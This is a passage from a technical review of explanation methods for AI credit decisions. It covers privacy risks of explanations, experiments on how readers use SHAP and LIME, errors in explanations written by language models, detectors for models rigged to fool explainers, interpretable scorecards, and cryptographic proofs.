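A lender can also reveal less about its model by giving a narrower reason for a refusal. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) tested this with interpretable rule-based models on three credit datasets. If the rule is "refuse anyone with an income under $5,000", the lender might tell a 20-year-old that it refuses people with an income under $5,000 who are 20 or younger. The statement is true, but it reveals the outcome for fewer people. Over up to 2,000 queries, such explanations usually made copying the model slower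 on two of the datasets than disclosing the full rule did. Sometimes they revealed hardly more than giving no explanation.

Zhong and colleagues count these explanations as completely faithful because everyone who fits the description is refused. By the same test, LIME's explanations wrongly covered 20% of accepted applicants in one dataset and 16% in another. But the narrower reason could mislead the 20-year-old, who might wait until her next birthday and reapply, although her age made no difference. It may also violate Regulation B's requirement that reasons be accurate.

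#### Added noise

Gul and Homayounvala added random noise to the SHAP values of a fraud model that three simulated institutions had trained jointly. Accuracy in identifying training records fell from 51.58% to 49.75%, while eight of the ten most influential features stayed in the top ten. The drop is weak evidence about whether noise works, because the joint model was already leaking almost nothing and, with 1,200 test cases, chance alone typically moves such a figure by about 1.4 points. The researchers didn't add noise to the explanations of the model that had leaked more.

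The noise may also have damaged the explanations more than the top-ten figure suggests. Gul and Homayounvala first shrank the attributions so that none could exceed 0.8, and their formula implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.94. If every explanation received its own noise at that level, the reasons given for an individual customer's result would be mostly random, even if the ranking averaged over many customers stayed largely the same. Adding noise to the model itself was worse still, reducing its fraud detection to the level of guessing.

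Protecting the applicant's own inputs with noise is harder than protecting the training data. Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy, a formal guarantee, would require different applicants to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations, which would defeat the purpose of the explanations.

#### Query limits

Limiting queries works only if the limit is low. In Luo and colleagues' tests on the credit card data, raising the number of queries from 100 to 1,600 reduced the neural network errors by only 0.03 for one outsider and 0.05 for the other. Copying a model usually took more queries. With only 100, Cutpurse sometimes did worse than the methods it was meant to beat, but in the examples Magara and colleagues describe, it had overtaken them by 250. Oksuz and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread queries over several identities, and that copying with few queries can look like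 ordinary use.

A strict limit would also obstruct people who query a model in the public interest, such as the campaigners who tested Upstart's prices or an examiner who needs thousands of queries. A lender could instead limit anonymous users and give examiners wider access under a duty of confidentiality. It might also use cryptography to prove certain facts about its model without revealing the model. Neither measure protects an explanation that has already left the lender, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend storing such explanations as sensitive personal data, with encryption, restricted access and a deletion date.

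## Experiments with people who read the explanations

An explanation that is faithful and reveals nothing private still protects nobody if the reader can't use it to catch a bad decision. Experiments with readers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation or feel they understand it, whether they trust the model more after reading it, and whether they make better decisions. If a model wrongly recommends refusing a reliable borrower, a loan officer who finds the explanation clear, trusts the model and refuses the loan would count as a success on the first two measures, despite making the wrong decision. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025), an experiment on how to explain AI credit decisions to consumers, therefore included a judgement task as well as questions about comprehension and attitudes.

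### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Specialists who build and check models should be best able to use SHAP. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used census records to predict who earned over $50,000. Five had SHAP charts, and six had charts of an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

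On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the test, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available, and a lender would be making the same mistake if it treated a reputable method as proof of accuracy.

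Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw normal charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The scrambled charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but made no significant difference to how ready they thought it was for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above neutral. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant on a chart explaining one person's prediction, and 55% didn't understand them at all.

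People read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less mental effort. The two groups saw different models and different chart designs, so the difference may not be due to SHAP alone. People with more machine-learning experience were more reluctant to deploy the model, so a bank's validators might do better than the average participant. But validators who confidently misread a chart would have no reason to ask for help.

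### Trust in a model that readers would reject

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They built a bail-decision model that used race and gender, which law students had said it should ignore. It did not use past jail terms or missed court dates, which the students considered most relevant. The researchers then randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

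| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one answer could change a percentage by ten points, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss as chance. All three explanations matched the model's decisions in at least 97% of test cases. An explanation could do this without using race or gender because other features carried much of the same information. A validator who checked only how often an explanation agreed with the model would have passed the misleading ones.

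The students' written comments suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender in the explanation. An auditor who clears a lender because race has an attribution of zero relies on the same test. Six more students could request different explanations, including how the model treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This is promising for interactive audits, but six people are too few to establish how well they work.

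The explanations were lists of if-then rules, not SHAP or LIME output, and the students faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so the experiment is stronger evidence about readers than about either method. Slack and colleagues showed that SHAP and LIME can fail to rank a protected characteristic first, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how readers may respond when such a characteristic is missing from an explanation. Neither team tested both steps together on a lending model.

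Misleading explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer participants followed the AI's advice when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none, and they tended to go with their own intuition. Many people have opinions about pop songs, which may make them harder to sway than someone reading an unfamiliar credit file.

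### Loan decisions by lay people

Two recent experiments asked members of the public to act as loan officers. In the larger one, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each assessed ten applications. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five types of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through a dashboard or a chatbot. The table leaves out a second scripted chatbot, which produced similar results to the first.

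| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Correct first decisions kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time taken (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The third row is the most relevant to a safeguard because it covers cases where the participant was right and the AI was wrong. In these cases, participants who saw explanations gave up their correct answers much more often than those who saw only the AI's advice. They also switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

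The AI was right 70% of the time, so someone who always copied it would have beaten the average of every group. At that accuracy, each participant saw about three wrong recommendations, which makes the third row a rough measure for any one person. The experiment can't isolate the effect of SHAP because each interface combined five methods.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested explanation types separately. They gave 288 people eight practice applications with feedback, then paid a bonus of £0.12 for each correct decision on eight more. Shapley explanations raised the estimated odds of a correct decision by about 40%, which would turn a 60% success rate into 68%. But the result (*p* = 0.035) did not meet the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses, so the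 experiment leaves open whether Shapley explanations help a little or not at all.

Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than Shapley ones, yet the estimated benefit of counterfactuals was slightly larger, at about 48%. That result also missed the threshold, but it is a reason not to choose an explanation by how clear people say it is. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect, with high confidence more than tripling the odds that people followed the recommendation.

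Neither study tested people who were explaining a refusal to a real customer or reading about their own. Even *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), which took the consumer's perspective, asked 400 people in France to imagine that a lender had refused to lend them €1,500. A real applicant has more reason to study the explanation and knows whether the facts in it are true, so she might catch errors that these participants couldn't.

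### Professionals and real loans

Professionals don't necessarily get more from explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports a test in which fraud analysts first saw only transaction data, then also a model's fraud score, and finally an explanation of the score. Some explanations were deliberately random.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Fraud caught |
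|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random explanation | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, while the explanations slowed them down without improving their performance. TreeSHAP and LIME did no better than random explanations at helping them catch fraud. Analysts caught less fraud after they were given explanations, but this drop is harder to interpret because they also raised fewer false alarms. The explanations also always came last, so practice or a different mix of transactions could have contributed. Such tests can also involve very few experts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which reports an earlier test of TreeSHAP and LIME on a working fraud-prevention system,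 had three professional analysts.

Professionals may also read their own beliefs into an explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment outside finance in which some counsellors received SHAP explanations of an algorithm's assessments. The explanations allowed the counsellors' prior beliefs to influence their decisions and made them overconfident in some options. A loan officer who already distrusts young borrowers could similarly take a negative attribution for a short credit history as confirmation.

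*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides the best evidence that readers can catch discrimination. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with help from an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

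But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that they didn't want to know about discrimination they profited from. A bank that rewards staff for repaid loans could create the same incentive, and many bank executives already say they would accept a less transparent model for better returns. Besides making explanations available, a bank therefore has to require someone to read them, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment.

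In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and improved their decisions.

Trials with working credit staff are still rare. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, an entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, describes a 2025 experiment with 200 to 300 loan underwriters, officers and processors. It tests when an AI should signal approval or refusal, not whether staff can use SHAP. Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a year-long trial that gives some bank loan officers an AI assistant and measures approval rates and loan performance. A trial of that length can capture habits that a session of ten imaginary loans would miss, such as staff no longer opening the explanations.

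### Explanations written by language models

If few people can read a SHAP chart, one remedy is to have a language model turn the attributions into prose. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) report in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that financial institutions are experimenting with this for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. Their interviews with 20 finance professionals indicated that staff will not adopt an AI tool unless they find it easy to understand, so firms have a practical reason to want readable text.

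Readers can understand SHAP values better from written accounts than from plots. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) compared the two for credit scoring. Readers of the plots did poorly on questions about how the model had reached its decision, and the gap in favour of the written accounts reached 50% on one question. Readers who spent longer on the written accounts also answered more accurately. Some respondents still found the plots more intuitive and efficient.

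Understanding a text better doesn't guarantee better decisions, and even a text that readers fully understand can be false. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used the GPT-4 chatbot were the worst at identifying the features that SHAP ranked highest. They also kept the fewest correct answers when the AI was wrong. He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding.

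Prose also adds a second place where an explanation can depart from the model. SHAP first turns the model's behaviour into attributions, which may be unfaithful or unstable, and the language model then turns the attributions into sentences, which may misstate them. Suppose SHAP gets the direction of a feature's effect right 90% of the time, and the text reports SHAP's direction correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 86% of the stated directions are right, including a few cases where two errors cancel out. The chance that all four reasons in a letter have the right direction is then

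$$0.86^4\approx 55\%$$

These percentages are invented, but they show why checking only one step isn't enough. A dishonest lender could also leave the SHAP values intact and change only the instructions for writing the text.

In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng audited the second step by checking whether the text named only features supplied as reasons, gave the right direction for each, and mentioned the most influential one. Their Phi-2 explanation of the $92,000 loan failed all three checks. Besides the reversed directions and missing loan amount described earlier, it cited age, which was not a supplied reason and had an attribution about one thirty-sixth the size of the loan amount's. It got the direction right only for home ownership.

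The prompt gave Phi-2 the information it needed to avoid these errors. It stated whether each listed factor raised or lowered risk and instructed Phi-2 to explain how the factors changed it. The prompt also contained the applicant's full profile, which is probably where the age came from. Pratama and Tseng suggest that what Phi-2 had learned about credit in general overrode the evidence. That could explain the reversed directions for the business venture and perhaps for age, but not for income, since the common belief that a high income reduces risk would have produced the right answer. Phi-2 may have treated every fact about a high-risk applicant as a reason for the high risk.

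Because the audit covered only one text, Pratama and Tseng propose checking several hundred to find out how often each error occurs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its texts reverse a direction, a lender would need to find no reversals in about 300 randomly chosen texts, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is just under 5%. Pratama and Tseng also recommend running all three checks on every text and using fixed wording in place of any text that fails.

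## Tests of manipulation detectors, sturdier explainers and interpretable models

People often fail to notice a misleading explanation, so researchers have looked for technical defences. An auditor can test a model for signs of manipulation, use an explainer that is harder to mislead, or require an interpretable model, which needs no explainer. Most tests of detectors and new explainers use the manipulation devised by Slack and colleagues, in which a model follows one rule for real applicants and another for the synthetic applicants that SHAP and LIME create. A lender that knew about a defence could adapt its manipulation, so a defence that works against the original version may offer less protection in practice.

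### Detecting a model with two rules

Conditional anomaly detection looks for values that are unusual in their context. For example, 30°C is normal for London in July but not in January. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) applies this idea to a model's decisions. If a model has a separate rule for synthetic applicants, its decisions about them will often differ from its decisions about similar real people.

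Their auditor can submit applications to the model but sees only its decisions, not its scores or code. The auditor also needs its own sample of real applicants.

1. The auditor submits part of the real sample to the model and stores the decisions.
2. SHAP or LIME generates synthetic applicants, and the auditor submits these along with the rest of the real sample.
3. For each newly submitted applicant, the program finds the most similar people among the stored cases. It measures the typical distance to those who got the same decision and to those who got the opposite one.
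4. It turns the two distances into a normality score, *s*.
5. It compares the scores of the real applicants with those of the synthetic ones. A large gap suggests manipulation.

The score in step 4 is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{opposite}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{opposite}}}$$

Suppose the model approves a synthetic applicant whose typical distance is 3 from approved neighbours and 1 from refused ones. The score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, so the approval looks odd. A refusal would have scored 0.75.

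For step 5, Carmichael and Scheirer plot the cumulative distribution of each set of scores and take the difference between the areas under the two curves. Over the full range from 0 to 1, this equals the average score of the real applicants minus that of the synthetic ones. They tried the test on German Credit and two criminal-justice datasets, with models that used a protected characteristic openly and models that disguised their use of it. The ranges in the table cover disguises that used either one or two innocuous features.

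| Dataset | LIME, undisguised | LIME, disguised | SHAP, undisguised | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Reoffending | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Crime in communities | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

Any alarm threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the disguised models from the others with SHAP, but with LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's synthetic applicants are less realistic, so even an undisguised model's decisions about them look odd.

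The narrow range for LIME is a practical problem because a real auditor has to set the threshold before knowing which models are disguised. There were no false alarms within these ranges, but the test included only three undisguised models per explainer. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all undisguised models would still have a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of the three.

A companion procedure repairs the explanation by discarding synthetic applicants with abnormally low scores and generating replacements until it has enough. SHAP or LIME then computes the explanation from those that remain. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the correlation between each explainer's ranking and the features that the model used. On German Credit, the manipulation cut the correlation from 0.27 to 0.18 for LIME and from 0.24 to 0.12 for SHAP, and the repair raised both to 0.27. These correlations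 are low even without manipulation, so the recovery is more informative than the level. On the reoffending data, SHAP recovered only part of the loss, rising from 0.24 to 0.26 or 0.28, compared with 0.29 for the undisguised model.

The detector needs few real records. On the reoffending data, its scoring hardly worsened when it had only 10% of the records. But it needs many queries, which a supplier may charge for. The paper recommends spacing out the queries so that the company doesn't notice the audit.

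The trial did not test the detector against an opponent who knew about it, or against a company that misleads explainers only some of the time, which Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge could be hard to catch. The detector also applies only to models with two rules. If a lender leaves its model alone and chooses flattering reference data for SHAP, the model treats similar applicants alike, so the detector has no anomaly to find.

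### More realistic synthetic applicants

A model can't apply a separate rule to synthetic applicants unless it can detect them. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) therefore tried to make them harder to detect. The title refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

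They illustrate the problem with a dataset of house sizes and prices. Ordinary SHAP may explain the model's output for a large house by substituting the price of a small one, a combination that rarely occurs. Their remedy is a data generator, a program that learns how features go together in real records and produces new records with similar patterns. For the large house, it would produce mostly large houses with high prices. The modified LIME takes its synthetic applicants from the generator instead of adding random noise, and the modified SHAP uses generated records as reference data.

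This test was harder than the detector's because Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja gave the dishonest model the same generators as the explainers, so the model could learn to recognise the improved synthetic applicants. They used the same three datasets as Carmichael and Scheirer and counted how often an explainer failed to identify the protected characteristic as important. Better sampling made both SHAP and LIME harder to mislead. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by swapping in feature values from real records, was the most robust even without a generator.

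"Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception" claims in its abstract that better sampling "prevents malicious manipulations", but then reports only increased robustness, which is a weaker result. The data generator used for this sampling also has to learn from real records. A lender that supplies these records can influence the explanation by choosing which ones to include, so the auditor would do better to collect its own.

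Carmichael and Scheirer describe two related explainers. Neighbourhood SHAP compares an applicant with similar people and reduces the effect of the manipulation, but they consider it unclear how good its explanations are compared with ordinary SHAP's. CLIME, a version of LIME, lets experts rule out impossible combinations of feature values, but the experts have to write these rules by hand. Every feature must also be categorical, so an income in dollars would have to be grouped into bands.

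### Conditional Shapley values

The conditional version of SHAP fills in missing features from people who resemble the applicant, so in principle it should not create unrealistic applicants that a model could treat differently. But it also assigns importance to features the model doesn't use.

An example shows how this affects an audit. Half of a lender's applicants are women, and 70% of the men but only 30% of the women have high incomes. An income-only model scores applicants with high incomes 1 and everyone else 0. A sex-only model scores men 1 and women 0. A woman with a low income scores 0 under both models, and the average score under both is 0.50.

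| | Interventional: sex | Interventional: income | Conditional: sex | Conditional: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only model | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Sex-only model | −0.50 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

An auditor who treated any attribution for sex as proof of discrimination would wrongly conclude from the conditional figures that the income-only model uses sex. The −0.10 is still a useful warning that income is associated with sex, but the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether a model uses sex directly or uses income as a proxy for it. The stronger the link between the two features, the closer the two models' conditional attributions become. If all men had high incomes and all women low ones, sex and income would each get −0.25 under both models.

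The auditor also has to estimate how the features are related, and a poor estimate would let unrealistic applicants back in. It is still unclear how well the method would withstand a lender who knew the auditor's estimate.

### Multiplying SHAP by LIME

SHLIME multiplies each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value. Chauhan and colleagues chose this combination because the two explainers fail under different conditions. They varied how well a model built to fool the explainers could tell synthetic records from real ones, as measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. SHAP began to give misleading explanations at an F1 of about 0.45. LIME did not do so until about 0.7, but it was easy to mislead above 0.8.

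On the reoffending data, SHLIME's accuracy at identifying the protected characteristic stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. But the adversarial models were trained to recognise the synthetic people generated by either LIME or SHAP, and none was designed to mislead the combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains ordinary models well.

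Multiplication has its own drawbacks. If either explainer gives sex a value of zero, the product is zero, however large the other value is. Multiplying also loses the direction of an effect. For example, values of −0.2 and −0.3 give +0.06, so a lender couldn't tell from the product whether a feature had counted against an applicant.

### Explaining decisions without new queries

Rule of Thumb works from decisions the model has already made about real people, so it needs no synthetic applicants. It measures how much someone guessing the decision would learn from each feature. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant would estimate her chance of approval as the overall approval rate. Learning that she recently missed a payment lowers the estimate, and the size of the drop is the importance of the missed payment.

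To calculate these changes, *Rule of Thumb* fits one additive model to all the recorded decisions:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Bigr)\quad\text{for every set of features } J$$

*C(x)* is the recorded decision, *G* is the starting point before any feature is known, and *f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)* is the importance of feature *j* for this applicant. *F* converts the total into a probability. During training, the program hides randomly selected features at each step and adjusts the functions so that the remaining features predict the decision as well as possible.

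The table shows how often each method ranked the hidden protected characteristic first. Each row contains two manipulated models, one built to mislead LIME and one to mislead SHAP.

| Dataset and number of innocuous features | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reoffending, one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
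| Reoffending, two | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Crime in communities, one | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Crime in communities, two | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

SHAP does better than LIME if the auditor reads beyond the top-ranked feature. On the German Credit dataset, SHAP ranked sex second in 40% of explanations and third in 5%, while LIME ranked it second or third in only 2%.

*Rule of Thumb*'s near-perfect results come from an easy test. The German Credit model judged real applicants by sex alone, so sex predicted every decision. A slight bias against women would be harder to detect. The manipulated models were also built to mislead SHAP and LIME, not the new method. *Rule of Thumb* calls the method invulnerable to such attacks, which is fair for models that treat synthetic applicants differently from real ones. But the method depends entirely on the recorded decisions, so a lender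 that falsified its records could mislead it.

The method also measures what predicts a decision, which may differ from what the model used. It can assign importance to traits that the model never received. The team used this to test a language model that screened CVs, adding race, gender and political orientation to the explanation, and found that these traits had negligible importance. An examiner could look for proxies in loan decisions the same way. But the method is a poor source of reasons for a US refusal letter, because Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually considered. In one case from a diabetes model, a person's age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

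Rule of Thumb is most useful to an auditor who has records but can't submit new applications. Its paper notes that the EU AI Act gives authorities access to a high-risk system's datasets but normally doesn't let them query the model freely. Auditors usually get around this by building a copy of the model and explaining the copy. In the paper's repeat of a journalistic audit of Amazon's product rankings, several copies with accuracies between 69% and 72% agreed on the most important feature but differed on the ones after it. A company could therefore blame an unwelcome finding on the auditor's choice of copy.

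### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed a more radical remedy in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Pratama and Tseng write that her conclusion follows from the failures of post hoc explanation. Her main argument has four steps.

1. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
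2. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, a reader can't tell which one, so the reader can't fully trust the explanation or the model behind it.
3. When the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do, a carefully built interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
4. Organisations should therefore not use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

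The first two steps apply better to LIME than to SHAP. LIME's line imitates the model, so it can be wrong about a nearby applicant. SHAP doesn't imitate the model, and its attributions can be exact. But even from an exact attribution, an applicant may not learn what she wants to know, such as whether a higher income would help, so the broader objection still applies to SHAP.

The main counter-argument concerns step 3. If black boxes predict default better, banning them would mean more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Banks also have a financial reason to use machine learning. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites estimates by Alonso and Carbó that it could reduce a bank's regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%.

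### Accuracy on credit data

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid:

$$\text{AUC}=P\bigl(f(X_{\text{default}})>f(X_{\text{repaid}})\bigr)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The most familiar interpretable model is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. An additive model is more flexible because it replaces each weight with a curve:

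$$\text{log odds}=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}f_j(x_j)$$

The risk can therefore fall steeply as income rises from $20,000 to $40,000 and hardly change above $100,000. The best-known version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, builds the curves from small trees, adjusting one feature's curve at a time over thousands of rounds. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, the terms of such a model explain each prediction exactly. A lender can read them off a chart without generating synthetic applicants.

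The table below lists AUCs from three recent comparisons. The last row comes from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026).

| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| 32,581 loan applications (Pratama and Tseng) | 0.866 | Not tested | 0.940 |
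| Credit card customers in Taiwan (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | Not tested | 0.775 |

On LendingClub data, Schwartz and colleagues trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The additive model performed slightly better than the tree ensemble. It performed nearly as well with only ten of the 87 features, which makes it much easier to check. But all three models predicted default poorly, so the data may have contained little complex structure for the tree ensemble to capture. The researchers also didn't tune the models extensively.

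On the other two datasets, the tree ensembles clearly beat logistic regression. Pratama and Tseng also counted errors among 6,517 test applicants, of whom 1,422 defaulted. Each model used the cut-off that gave it the best F1 score on the training data.

| | Defaults missed | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 473 | 570 |
| Random forest | 370 | 44 |
| Combination of five models | 364 | 40 |

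If a missed default costs the lender five times as much as refusing a good borrower, the errors of logistic regression cost 55% more than those of the random forest. Logistic regression also refused 526 more applicants who would have repaid. Replacing the random forest with the even more complicated combination would reduce the cost of errors by less than 2%.

These results are strong evidence against replacing every tree ensemble with logistic regression, but weaker evidence against Rudin's argument, because neither comparison included an additive model. Some of the gap may exist only because logistic regression fits straight lines, and an additive model would close that part by fitting curves. The rest may come from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. An additive model can't capture these unless the analyst adds terms for pairs of features.

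Pair terms can make a model harder to read. When Schwartz and colleagues added them, one seemed to show that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default. They took this as a sign that the model defied financial logic. But a pair term only corrects the two separate curves, so it can be positive for people whose total risk is low. Even specialists can misread an interpretable model. They could safely leave the pair terms out here, since adding nine of them improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%.

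Another approach, penalised logistic tree regression, builds trees with only one or two splits, turns each split into a yes-or-no feature (such as "income below $30,000"), and adds these features to a logistic regression. A penalty removes most of the unhelpful features. Schwartz and colleagues found this method less accurate than both the additive model and the tree ensemble.

The evidence supports a requirement to try an additive model first more than it supports a ban on black boxes. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority's guidance on models for bank capital already recommends against overly complex models where simpler ones give similar results.

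### A scorecard with a black-box correction

A lender can also keep a readable scorecard and let a tree ensemble correct its errors. Kanziga and colleagues tested this on the Taiwanese data and reached an AUC of 0.776, almost the same as the tree ensemble alone. For each person, they calculated how much of the result came from the scorecard. If *p* is the scorecard's estimated probability and *c* is the correction, the share is

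$$\rho=\frac{p}{p+|c|}$$

They call a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if ρ is below 0.7. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese customers had fully interpretable predictions, and 69.5% of that group defaulted. For predictions driven by machine learning, the researchers use TreeSHAP to explain the correction, so the hybrid still depends on an explainer.

The ratio also depends on the size of the estimate, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge. With a correction of 0.05, ρ is 0.95 when the scorecard's estimate is 0.90, but 0.67 when it is 0.10. The second prediction counts as opaque although the correction is the same size.

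This complicates their most striking finding, which comes from survey data on Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction driven by machine learning, and people with at most a primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. Men and women barely differed. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default. If rural and less educated people have accounts less often, their estimates are lower, and the formula tends to class low estimates as opaque, so it may account for part of these gaps. The check is still worthwhile for lenders, because a hybrid could give some groups systematically worse explanations than others.

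### Proxies in a readable model

An interpretable model needs no separate explainer, so the lender has none to manipulate. The auditor still has to confirm that the lender uses the model it disclosed, which is one purpose of zero-knowledge proofs. The model can also discriminate. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja cite earlier work showing that proxies make bias hard to detect and prevent even in a fully transparent model.

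Suppose an additive scorecard makes five separate deductions of six points, for things like the applicant's area, school and type of previous lender. Each deduction applies to 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, so it lowers the average score of Black applicants by 2.4 points relative to white applicants. No single deduction looks serious, but together they create a gap of 12 points.

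With an additive model, an auditor can calculate each feature's contribution to the gap exactly:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)\mid\text{group A}]-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)\mid\text{group B}]\Bigr)$$

This calculation uses only real applicants, so a separate rule for synthetic ones can't distort it. But the auditor needs a representative sample and information about each applicant's race, which lenders often don't hold. The auditor also needs evidence beyond the curves to judge whether each feature predicts repayment well enough to justify its share of the gap.

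## Cryptographic proof that an explanation was computed as promised

It is harder to confirm that a lender uses the model it claims to use when that model is secret, because the lender could score applicants with one model and explain another, or invent the explanations. Applicants can rarely detect this by comparing explanations, since they have too few similar cases. With cryptography, the lender can instead prove that it ran the agreed explainer on the agreed model without revealing the model. Yadav and colleagues built such a system for LIME, called ExpProof.

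### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment ties the bank to one model before it makes any decisions. The bank feeds the model's weights and a random number into a function and publishes the short string it produces. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot feasibly find other weights that would produce it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose claims model has passed an audit. The commitment lets customers confirm that the insurer hasn't switched to another model since.

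A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that she qualifies for an income-dependent benefit without disclosing her income. A bank would prove that an applicant's decision and explanation both came from the model weights it had committed to.

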